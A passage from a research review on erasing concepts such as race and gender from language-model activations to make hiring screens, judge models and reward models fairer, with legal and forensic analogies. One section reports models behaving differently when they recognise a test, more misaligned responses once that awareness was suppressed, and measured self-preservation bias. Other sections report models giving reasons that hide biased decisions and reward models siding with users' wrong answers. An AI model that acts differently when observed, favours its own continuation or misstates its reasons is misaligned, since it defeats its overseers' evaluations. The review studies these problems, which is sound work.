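| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods slightly reversed the effect of stereotypes. LEACE weakened the effect of facts in every model, while in the two Llama 2 models SPLICE made it much stronger than it was originally. Preserving the covariance with a label therefore doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. Holsteg and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers, which limits its use for editing a whole model.

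The choice between LEACE and SPLICE provably makes no difference if one then trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations without penalising large weights. The choice does matter when the layers after the edit stay fixed, as in a judge model.

He et al. use a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each task group instead of overall. In the earlier example, it would remove the difference between female and male nurses and between female and male surgeons, but keep the difference between the jobs. Women and men would still differ on average, because more of the women are nurses. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the rule bars only the direct use of gender or also any difference in outcomes between women and men. In a test on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube. With the variant, linear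 classifiers regained most of the accuracy they had lost with LEACE.

Sparse-feature methods break activations into smaller parts so that researchers can try to remove only the target concept. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers can then switch off the features that seem to represent gender and leave the others on. Some gender information remains if they miss a feature, or if the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce also contains gender information.

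*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) permanently changes a model's weights using features found in its embedding matrix, the table that turns each piece of text into numbers the model can process. This is meant to make the model forget a subject, such as Harry Potter, so that it answers questions on that subject no better than chance but keeps its other knowledge. An evaluator usually needs a temporary edit instead. For example, a hiring tool that must ignore gender when it scores an application may still need the right pronoun when it writes to the applicant's referee.

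## Does removing a concept internally make a model's judgments ignore it?

Later layers may recover a concept after an edit, so researchers have to check the model's decisions to learn whether the edit works. Karvonen and Marks did this for hiring, testing their version of affine concept editing and anti-bias instructions on the same résumés.

### Instructions in short and realistic prompts

The experiment used 111 real information technology résumés, each in versions with names and pronouns that suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. The model acted as a screening agent and answered "yes" or "no" to interviewing the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions: a reminder that discrimination is illegal, a longer warning from Tamkin and colleagues, a request to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about fairness. The longer warning and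 the fairness statement told the model not to favour any group, including disadvantaged ones.

With a short prompt, the four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and edit) treated Black and white candidates almost the same. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, Mistral Small 24B chose Black candidates for interviews 11.6 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés, up from 1.9 points. With the long fairness statement alone, the gap was 13 points.

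Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also favoured Black candidates, by 7 to 9 points on average. The gap shrank to between 0 and 4 points when the models gave brief reasons before answering, although that test included an older Claude model. It grew again, to between 5 and 8 points, when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The average biases consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the bias, but the bias stayed about the same size after they deleted it.

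Every prompt in the study contained an instruction, so the results show how much bias remained but not whether the instructions reduced it. Sklansky made the same criticism of some jury experiments.

Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks, including hiring. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minority groups. Overcorrection in safety training could explain this, but the study has no direct evidence for it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women on Japanese-style résumés, even with a fairness instruction. However, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which drew on the résumés of Karvonen and Marks, found no significant difference in hiring rates between demographic groups. The internal signals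 that influence hiring still differed between groups, so a difference in a model's activations need not show up in its decisions.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. For example, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her military experience would transfer to a private company, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

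### What the edit changed

Karvonen and Marks edited the four open-weight models using directions derived from Tamkin and colleagues' synthetic scenarios, so the résumés were a different kind of text from the one used to find the directions. The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over the four instructions, calculated from the published rates.

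| Model | Short prompt | Meta | Meta, edited | General Motors and top 10% | Same, edited | College instead of name | Same, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 5.3 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

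The edit reduced the gap in every model and setting, usually to less than a point. For gender, Mistral had the largest average gap after the edit, at 2.4 points, down from 6.8.

The last two columns come from a test that ordinary blinding would fail. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly white and of roughly similar standing. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of the difference even though its race direction came from texts unrelated to these colleges. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not only to other differences between the colleges.

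The averages look better than the individual results because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the college test, under the warning from Tamkin and colleagues, Gemma-3 12B went from favouring candidates from the Black colleges by 8.6 points to favouring the others by 4.5. With the Meta description and the instruction about hidden assumptions, the same model's preference for women grew from 3.6 points to 5.4. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each gap is based on 222 pairs of decisions and one changed decision moves it by 0.45 points.

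The edit also changed how many people got an interview. With the General Motors description and the long fairness statement, Gemma-3 12B originally accepted 50.9% of white candidates and 60.4% of Black candidates. After the edit, it accepted 80.2% of both groups, about 20 points above the higher original rate. With the Meta description, Gemma's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%.

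Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. But correcting bias would more naturally put the new rate between the two old ones, and in these cases it lies outside them. Their explanation could still be right if knowing a candidate's race had made the model stricter with everyone. Christian and Mazor found shifts of this kind that affected all groups together. Alternatively, the edit may have disturbed something unrelated to race. With the short prompt, the edit changed the overall rates by at most 1.8 points, so it doesn't make the models more lenient in general.

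A blind baseline would help to settle whether the edited models judge candidates as they would have without information about race. It would have been easy to collect by running the unedited models on résumés without names or pronouns. Without it, the experiment shows only that the edit brings the models close to invariance between groups.

The smaller Gemma-3 lost the most on the MMLU knowledge test, 3.7 percentage points, while the larger Gemma-3 lost 1.1, Gemma-2 lost 0.5 and Mistral lost 0.1. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model judges résumés, and the study had no record of which candidates deserved an interview. A model could keep its general knowledge and still become worse at telling a strong candidate from a weak one.

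The study also doesn't show how the edit would work without an instruction, since the edited models received the same four instructions as the unedited ones. It covered only two races and two genders, its prompts had no detailed job descriptions, and the editing experiments could not include the commercial models.

### An edit that transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models made admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants. An admissions profile listed the applicant's grades, number of student clubs, number of strong recommendation letters, and a first name that suggested a race.

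For each profile, Nguyen and Tan compared the model's answers under names of four races. They counted "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, took the standard deviation of the four answers, and averaged it over all profiles. They multiplied this average by 100 to get a bias score, which is 0 if race never changes the answer and 50 if the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two.

Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score from 13.54 to 19.60 in admissions and from 8.55 to 20.34 in hiring. Telling it that the user did not support affirmative action lowered the score to zero, because Gemma then rejected every applicant.

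Nguyen and Tan then looked for a race subspace, a set of many directions that together encode race. Their method, distributed alignment search, copies part of one applicant's activation into another's and learns which part to copy so that the model answers as if the second applicant had the first one's name. In the main edit, they replaced each applicant's component in this subspace with the average over all races, much as affine concept editing sets a component to a neutral value.

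| Model and task | Bias score | Asian applicants accepted | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| The same, edited | 5.75 | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| The same, edited | 5.31 | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 | 56.0% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
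| The same, edited | 9.58 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 | 83.0% | 65.8% | 78.8% | 50.0% |
| The same, edited | 37.84 | 19.8% | 68.8% | 54.5% | 84.5% |

The edit cut Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In LLaMA, it reversed the bias instead of removing it. The unedited model hired Asian applicants far more often than white ones, and the edited model hired white applicants more often, by an even wider margin.

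In Gemma's admissions decisions, setting the component to zero worked better than averaging, lowering the bias score to 2.60. In hiring decisions, the same edit made Gemma reject every applicant, much as simple ablation had disabled the Gemma-3 models.

Editing a race subspace that Nguyen and Tan had found from Gemma's admissions decisions also reduced bias in its hiring decisions, lowering the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. The edit failed when they presented the same admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of sentences. The bias score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but only because the model accepted about 4% of applicants instead of about 41%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the edit seemed to work, but replacing the whole activation with an average worked about equally well, so the result doesn't show that targeting the race subspace helped. In LLaMA, the edits did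 not meaningfully reduce bias in any new setting.

### Why the two studies differ

Some of the difference comes from how the studies measure bias. Karvonen and Marks compare interview rates, so a résumé that succeeds only under a Black name cancels one that succeeds only under a white name. Nguyen and Tan count both cases. Their edit did well by the first measure on Gemma's hiring decisions, reducing the gap between the most and least favoured races from 7.5 points to 1.5. Conversely, the small gaps that Karvonen and Marks report don't show how many résumés still got a different answer when the name changed.

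Karvonen and Marks's edit still worked when moved from synthetic scenarios to real résumés, while Nguyen and Tan's failed on prompts with bullet points. Measurement doesn't explain these results, but the edits themselves were very different. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction for race and one for gender, at every layer and position. Nguyen and Tan changed 500 of 2,048 dimensions in Gemma and 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA, at one layer and only at the last position in the prompt. Removing so many dimensions is risky whatever they represent. When Nguyen and Tan removed 500 random dimensions as a control, Gemma rejected every applicant in both tasks.

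A difference of means over many texts identifies whatever distinguishes texts about Black people from texts about white people, whereas distributed alignment search identifies whatever changes the model's decisions in one task. The subspace it finds at the last position, where the model is about to answer, may therefore include the way race affects an admissions decision in one format. This would explain the failure with the bulleted list, but not why a subspace learned from the list worked on ordinary sentences, where it lowered Gemma's score from 10.94 to 6.44.

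Model size may also matter, since Karvonen and Marks used models with at least four times as many parameters, and these larger models may represent race more consistently. Neither study varied these features one at a time. Given the random-dimension control, the size of the edit is the best-supported explanation for the collapsed acceptance rates, but any explanation for the poor transfer is still a guess.

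### Correcting a judge's scores

Beyond hiring, researchers have tried similar edits on models that score text, as most judge models do. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, gave seven judges 4,500 answers to score from 1 to 10, each with and without irrelevant cues. One cue attributed the answer to GPT-2, an old, weak model. Another said that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. The scores without cues provide a blind baseline, which the hiring studies lack.

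Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points in GPT-4.1 and 0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B, while favourable cues had much less effect. The note about unhappy reviewers lowered scores the most, by an average of 1.56 points in Llama.

Xu and colleagues then estimated a direction for each bias in three open models and subtracted a multiple of it from the activation at one layer. This brought the scores of affected answers close to their baseline. Adding the direction to answers without a cue lowered their scores in the same way. Random directions of equal size had at most a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result. A direction for the wrong type of bias had about half the effect of the right one, which suggests that the biases overlap inside the model.

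Xu and colleagues call this a test of what causes the bias and do not propose it as a remedy. They applied the correction only where they knew a cue had lowered an answer's score by at least two points. An examiner given an answer with a cue doesn't know whether the cue has affected the score or by how much. Xu and colleagues also trained a detector on the activations to predict which scores a cue would lower. On three new sets of questions, it ranked an affected answer above an unaffected one 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. The detector might help choose which cases to run again blind.

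Unlike ablation, subtracting a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount. This preserves the differences between cases and shifts even verdicts that were already fair.

### Fair verdicts that change too

*Breaking the Mirror* shows how much damage this can do. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and three other models voted on which summary was better. The paper used their votes to sort the judge's choices into unjustified preferences for its own summary, justified preferences for its own summary, and correct choices of GPT-3.5's.

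The experimenters then tried to change the judge's behaviour by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its activations. They made one steering vector from the average difference between biased and unbiased cases, and found another by searching for a vector that produced the desired choices. They also tried fine-tuning the judge. The table shows the share of choices that changed. An ideal method would change all the choices in the first column of figures and none in the other two.

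| Method | Unjustified choice of own summary | Justified choice of own summary | Correct choice of rival's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Average difference, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Average difference, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

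The average-difference vector reversed nearly all the justified choices as well as 97% of the unjustified ones, so it mostly turned a judge that preferred its own summaries into one that preferred its rival's. A prompt that warned the judge about its bias corrected none of the unjustified choices. When the judge was shown who wrote each summary, the optimised vector reversed a larger share of justified choices than of unjustified ones.

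Even the 97% is doubtful. People who checked the reference votes agreed with only 43.8% of those that had labelled the judge's preference unjustified. Each case had only two summaries, so in most of these cases people preferred the judge's original choice, and the edit's supposed correction replaced it with the summary they liked less.

Fine-tuning was more selective, changing about half of the unjustified choices and roughly a tenth of the others. It may have had an advantage, because the experimenters trained the model on examples of all three kinds, possibly including the test examples.

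### Biases that separate cleanly from quality

Edits have worked better on reward models, which score answers to train another model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed directions for several biases from five reward models. They mention a 2020 precedent in which Ravfogel and colleagues removed unwanted biases from a tweet classifier.

Fein and colleagues found a direction for length by comparing concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. They used the difference between the two groups' means as the direction and removed it from the last layer. In most reward models, the only step after this layer is a weighted sum that gives the score, and a weighted sum can't recover the concept from a nonlinear trace.

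The oldest of the five models gave longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.61 between length and score on a general benchmark. The edit reduced the correlation to 0.07. Several newer models, trained on data meant to prevent a preference for length, had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. The edit reduced this fault too.

All five models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and removing a direction for uncertainty made the penalty smaller. The edited models still preferred a direct answer when they could identify it as correct. Removing a direction for an answer's position in a list helped in three of the five models.

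These edits had little effect on the reward models' accuracy. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 was 70.1% before editing. It stayed the same without the uncertainty direction and fell to 69.3% without the length direction, the position direction or all three. When the models picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, removing the length direction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

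The results were more mixed when the unwanted signal was partly useful. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Removing the directions for confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which had already been using confidence sensibly. Removing only half of each component left the second model's correlation unchanged.

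Agreement with the user was even harder to reduce. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models preferred to agree 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not lower this without making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other problems. Agreeing with a wrong answer and agreeing with a correct one look much alike in the models' activations.

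Whether an edit can remove only the bias therefore depends on how the model represents that bias. Length can vary while correctness stays the same, and Fein and colleagues built their examples so that it did. Self-preference and agreement with the user are tied to the judge's assessment of which answer is correct, so a direction that captures them also captures part of that assessment.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) try to separate such signals with sparse autoencoders, switching off only the features that respond consistently to an answer's presentation. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark by an average of 7.3 percentage points while preserving overall performance. They say that suppressing activations directly makes reward models worse because style is entangled with other information. Fein and colleagues measured small losses, which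 suggests that this isn't true of every surface feature.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of a test

Researchers also use these edits on the model under evaluation, to stop it from behaving differently because it recognises a test. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from its representations of being tested. The model then mentioned tests less often and, in some cases, gave misaligned responses more often. Anthropic used the method again in 2026 on a larger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, suppressing test awareness hardly changed how often Nemotron 49B showed a self-preservation bias, while strengthening it lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. The model seldom mentioned being tested even before the edit, so there may have been little to suppress. Such edits are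 also hard to check. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could detect the difference between tests and ordinary use in the activations of six open models, but this signal barely predicted whether a model would mention a test. Strong steering also made one model return empty answers. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which used a model that outputs a marker when it detects a test, steering vectors had less effect than a line in the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation.

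## What is lost when an evaluator no longer has the information?

A method that keeps a fact out of a verdict completely can still make the verdict worse, because the evaluator may have needed the fact. Courts have long accepted this drawback for some kinds of evidence. Wistrich and colleagues divide the rules that exclude relevant evidence into intrinsic rules, which are meant to make verdicts more accurate, and extrinsic rules, which serve some other policy regardless of their effect on accuracy. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an intrinsic rule, excludes evidence when the risk of confusing or misleading the jury outweighs its value as proof. Attorney-client privilege is extrinsic, and it can exclude the most informative evidence in a case.

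An intrinsic rule, which excludes evidence to improve accuracy, makes sense only if the evaluator would misuse that evidence. An evaluator who weighed every fact properly would never do worse, on average, by learning another. Some American courts apply the rules of evidence more loosely when a judge sits without a jury, on the theory that a professional will weigh the evidence more carefully. An extrinsic rule, which excludes evidence for other reasons, reduces accuracy even when the evaluator is perfect. A better evaluator usually loses more accuracy under such a rule, because it would have learned more from the evidence. If AI evaluators get better at weighing facts, there will be less reason to hide facts for the sake of accuracy, and hiding them for other reasons will reduce accuracy more.

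### A test that understates one group's skill

Suppose a test measures skill accurately in group A but understates it by 5 points in group B. An applicant from B with a true skill of 72 scores 67, and an applicant from A with a true skill of 70 scores 70. An evaluator who knows each applicant's group and the flaw in the test adds back the 5 points and ranks the applicant from B first. A blind evaluator ranks that applicant second and marks everyone from B 5 points too low.

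Telling the blind evaluator about the flaw hardly helps. The evaluator could add the average error, 1 point, to everybody's score. The mean squared error would fall from 5 to 4, but scores for members of B would still be 4 points too low, scores for members of A would be 1 point too high, and nobody's rank would change.

Invariance and agreement with the blind baseline are both misleading here because they measure whether the group affected the verdict, and in this case it should. The informed evaluator is right, but it fails both tests because it gives different verdicts on identical scores from A and B, and its verdicts on B are 5 points away from the blind ones.

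Knowing the group helps only if the evaluator makes roughly the right correction. An evaluator that adds *c* points to B's scores is wrong by |5 − *c*|, which is less than the blind evaluator's error of 5 only if *c* is between 0 and 10. An evaluator that adds 12 points is wrong by 7, and one that is prejudiced against B and deducts 3 points is wrong by 8.

Even when the group is hidden, another variable may stand in for it. Suppose 80% of applicants from a northern postcode and 10% from a southern one belong to B, whatever their scores. A model that learns to predict skill from the score and the postcode, without the group, will add 4 points to northern scores and 0.5 to southern ones. The table shows how far each evaluator's estimate would then be from the applicant's true skill.

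| Applicant (invented example) | Has only the score | Has the postcode too | Knows the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, north | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Group B, south | −5 | −4.5 | 0 |
| Group A, north | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| Group A, south | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |

The postcode partly replaces the group, and the largest errors fall on people who are unusual for their neighbourhood. Here the substitution mostly helps B, but it can just as easily do harm. In redlining, lenders refuse whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or not white, without needing to ask anyone's race. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives this as one way in which blindness fails to prevent discrimination, and adds that nobody may notice the substitute. If a gay man deletes the sex and "interested in" fields from his Facebook profile, this almost surely doesn't hide that he is gay, because an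 informal study found that the sexual preferences of a man's male friends could predict his own.

### Anonymous job applications in France

A French field experiment suggests that missing information can cause this kind of loss in real hiring. A 2006 law required larger firms to use anonymous applications, but the government never enforced it. In 2009 the public employment service, Pôle emploi, started a voluntary programme instead. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates that programme.

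J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, describes the experiment's design in its summary, *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*. The agency invited firms with more than 50 employees that had asked it to screen applicants for them, and 62% agreed to take part. For each job, an agent first chose applicants with suitable skills. The researchers then randomly assigned the job to complete résumés or to anonymous ones, which left out the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The results cover 1,268 applicants. The minority group included people who were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in deprived neighbourhoods.

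The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 percentage points lower than for other candidates with complete résumés, and 13 points lower with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so anonymity changed whom they chose to interview.

Behaghel and colleagues attribute this partly to which firms volunteered. When résumés carried names, participating firms were more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than the firms that had declined. They also gave less weight to gaps in a minority candidate's work history. Minority candidates had more gaps, and the firms could no longer make this allowance once the résumés were anonymous.

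It isn't clear whether these firms had been judging minority candidates more accurately or favouring them. Unemployment in 2009 was 15% among immigrants and 8% among non-immigrants, so a period without work was probably weaker evidence against an immigrant. An employer who gave it less weight may have been making the same kind of correction as the evaluator who adds back 5 points. But the published results cover interviews and hiring, not job performance, so favouritism could also explain them.

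The experiment is also weak evidence about firms that discriminate against minorities, since such firms may have been more likely to decline to take part. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* warns that a compulsory scheme might have quite different effects. The government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of the experiment's results.

### Fairness through awareness

Dwork and colleagues propose replacing blindness with the principle that an evaluator should treat similar people similarly. A metric, *d*(*x*, *y*), gives the distance between two people *x* and *y* for the task in question, from 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters to 1 for people who are completely different. The evaluator *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome, and must satisfy

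*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, *D* can be the difference between the two people's chances of a "yes". If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of admission may then differ by at most 10 percentage points. Within this limit, the evaluator can pursue whatever aims it has.

The metric can take group membership into account. In the example of the flawed test, an applicant from B who scored 67 is as skilled as one from A who scored 72, so a good metric puts them at distance 0 and the evaluator has to give them the same chance. A blind evaluator that prefers higher scores can't treat them equally.

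Dwork and colleagues also describe a case with no flawed test. Suppose that the most talented students in a minority culture go into science and engineering while the less talented go into finance, and that the majority does the opposite. An organisation that recruits from economics without knowing this will get the majority's most talented people and the minority's less talented ones. It could still accept the same proportion of each group, and so look fair in the statistics.

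The main difficulty is the metric. Dwork and colleagues call its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply it. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) says that choosing a metric could require sociologists, legal scholars and experts in the field, and considers asking a panel to compare only a small sample of pairs. According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), the approach is unsuitable where no trustworthy metric exists. Hiring may be such a case, because it is hard to say how far apart two applicants are if they have equal experience but one has a bachelor's degree and the other a master's.

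Awareness also requires an evaluator who can be trusted with the information. Dwork and colleagues do not assume that the organisation making the decisions is trustworthy. In their online advertising example, a credit card company says which customers it wants for each offer, but a separate, trusted holder of the data classifies the customers and enforces the limit. So although they argue against blindness, they still keep sensitive information from the company, which has a motive to misuse it.

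### What AI evaluators lose

Training or prompting a model not to discriminate can stop it from making distinctions that it should make. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested ten models on 16,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One question describes a clothing shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads, and asks which the shop might refuse to let an interviewee wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the right answer is the cap. A model that never treats religions differently would pick the third option, that neither requires accommodation.

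Wang, Phan and colleagues found that existing debiasing methods can make models worse at such questions, even when the answer is a matter of fact. Developers could easily miss this, because 32 of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed count any difference between groups as a fault. Four of the researchers' own eight question sets depend on values, though, and are easier to dispute than the legal questions. One is about whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit from particular groups, and an opponent of affirmative action would not consider a group-blind answer there a mistake.

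Reviewing earlier work, Christian and Mazor report that prompts meant to reduce a model's bias, when they work, often also make it less sensitive to facts that should affect the decision.

Context can also improve grading, as the reference answers did for DeepSeek-V3 on ordinary pairs of answers. Earlier ratings might help too, but the anchoring experiments gave judges random scores or wrong labels, which are much less useful than a competent colleague's opinion. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance test, a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.76 points. If a right label raised it by 3 points (an invented figure), showing the judge earlier labels would improve average accuracy only if more than 72% of them were right.

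An evaluation can often use an earlier rating without showing it to the judge. The judge scores the work blind, and ordinary software then averages the two scores. If the errors in the two scores are independent and of similar size, averaging reduces the typical error by about 30%. If the judge has seen the earlier score, the errors are no longer independent and the gain is smaller. Virginia Tech's comparison of a human score with an AI score also depends on this independence, since a reader who had seen the other score would be less likely to reveal a disagreement.

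### Facts that are allowed for one question and barred for another

Suppose an applicant's essay mentions running 100 metres in 11.9 seconds. That is very fast for a schoolgirl but unremarkable for a boy on an athletics team. An evaluator needs to know the applicant's gender to understand the achievement, but mustn't use it for anything else. Jurors have to make the same sort of distinction when a court gives them a limiting instruction. Wistrich and colleagues quote the legal scholar Mirjan Damaška, who says complying takes "remarkable self-control and intellectual delicacy".

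An instruction can make the distinction in a single run by telling the model to use gender only to interpret athletics results. But the experiments on judge models give little reason to expect the model to comply reliably.

Blinding needs two runs to draw the distinction, because in a single run the gender is either in the prompt or not. One model reads the original essay and replaces the time with a statement of how it compares with other runners' times for the same age and gender. A second model, which never receives the gender, scores the edited essay. The method is even simpler for the flawed test, where a program can add 5 points to B's scores and pass on only the corrected scores. Like the data holder that Dwork and colleagues describe, the program uses the sensitive fact so that the evaluator doesn't have to. Someone has to work out in advance which facts need translating, and a careless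 translation ("fast for a girl") would reveal the gender.

Within a single run, ablation has the same limitation as blinding. If it removes gender successfully, the model should no longer be able to use the word "she" to interpret the time. A developer can switch the edit off for one question and on for another, so there is no need to prepare two versions of the text. But if the first answer mentions the writer's gender and is included in the prompt for the second question, the edit has to remove it from there too. Ablation may also reduce the model's general ability, as it did in some of the hiring experiments.

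### Staged disclosure

Forensic laboratories can use linear sequential unmasking when an examiner needs information that may also cause bias. The examiner reaches a conclusion from the evidence alone before learning anything else. *Biased and Biasing* connects the FBI laboratory's greater use of this approach with the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose fingerprint the laboratory wrongly matched to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official review found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's print may start to find its features in a blurred print from the crime scene.

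*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a procedure in which a fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can then make only limited changes to the first analysis and must document them.

An expanded version covers other kinds of expert work. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should receive only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, should examine the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) offers laboratories a tool for applying this in casework.

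*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes Bill Thompson's reply to the objection that withholding context makes forensic decisions less accurate. Thompson modelled the decision mathematically. A fingerprint examiner who has seen photographs of murder victims may unconsciously accept a weaker resemblance as a match, and in the model, lowering the threshold this way can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. This supports withholding the photographs, which reveal nothing about whose print it is, but it does not support withholding information the examiner needs.

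Staging also provides something close to a blind baseline for a single human decision. If an admissions reader scores an essay before learning the applicant's home town and again after, the difference between the scores is some evidence of the town's influence, though it is imperfect because the reader remembers the first score and may want to appear consistent. If a rule bars any use of the home town, the first score should stand.

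A developer can use ordinary software to disclose information to a model in stages. The first run leaves out the sensitive fact, and the software stores the verdict. The second run includes the fact, and if the verdict changes by more than a set amount, the software refers the case to a person. The two runs can be separate conversations, so the first verdict doesn't have to be in the model's context when it gives the second.

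It may be wise to keep the first verdict out of the second run, because an early commitment might introduce a new bias. In the experiment by Bessis and colleagues, asking for a rating halfway through the evidence made the order of the evidence matter more, for both people and the two GPT models. However, the experiment did not test the forensic procedure, because it did not restrict later changes to the rating.

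In one experiment, Christian and Mazor gave models the verdicts reached by blinded copies of themselves. This is closer to staged disclosure, but in reverse order, because the models had the full case from the start and received the blind verdict afterwards.

Christian and Mazor also recognise that fairness sometimes requires awareness. They suggest training models to give their copies carefully chosen information instead of only removing details. For the applicant from B who scored 67, the model would ideally give its copy the corrected score of 72 and leave out the group.
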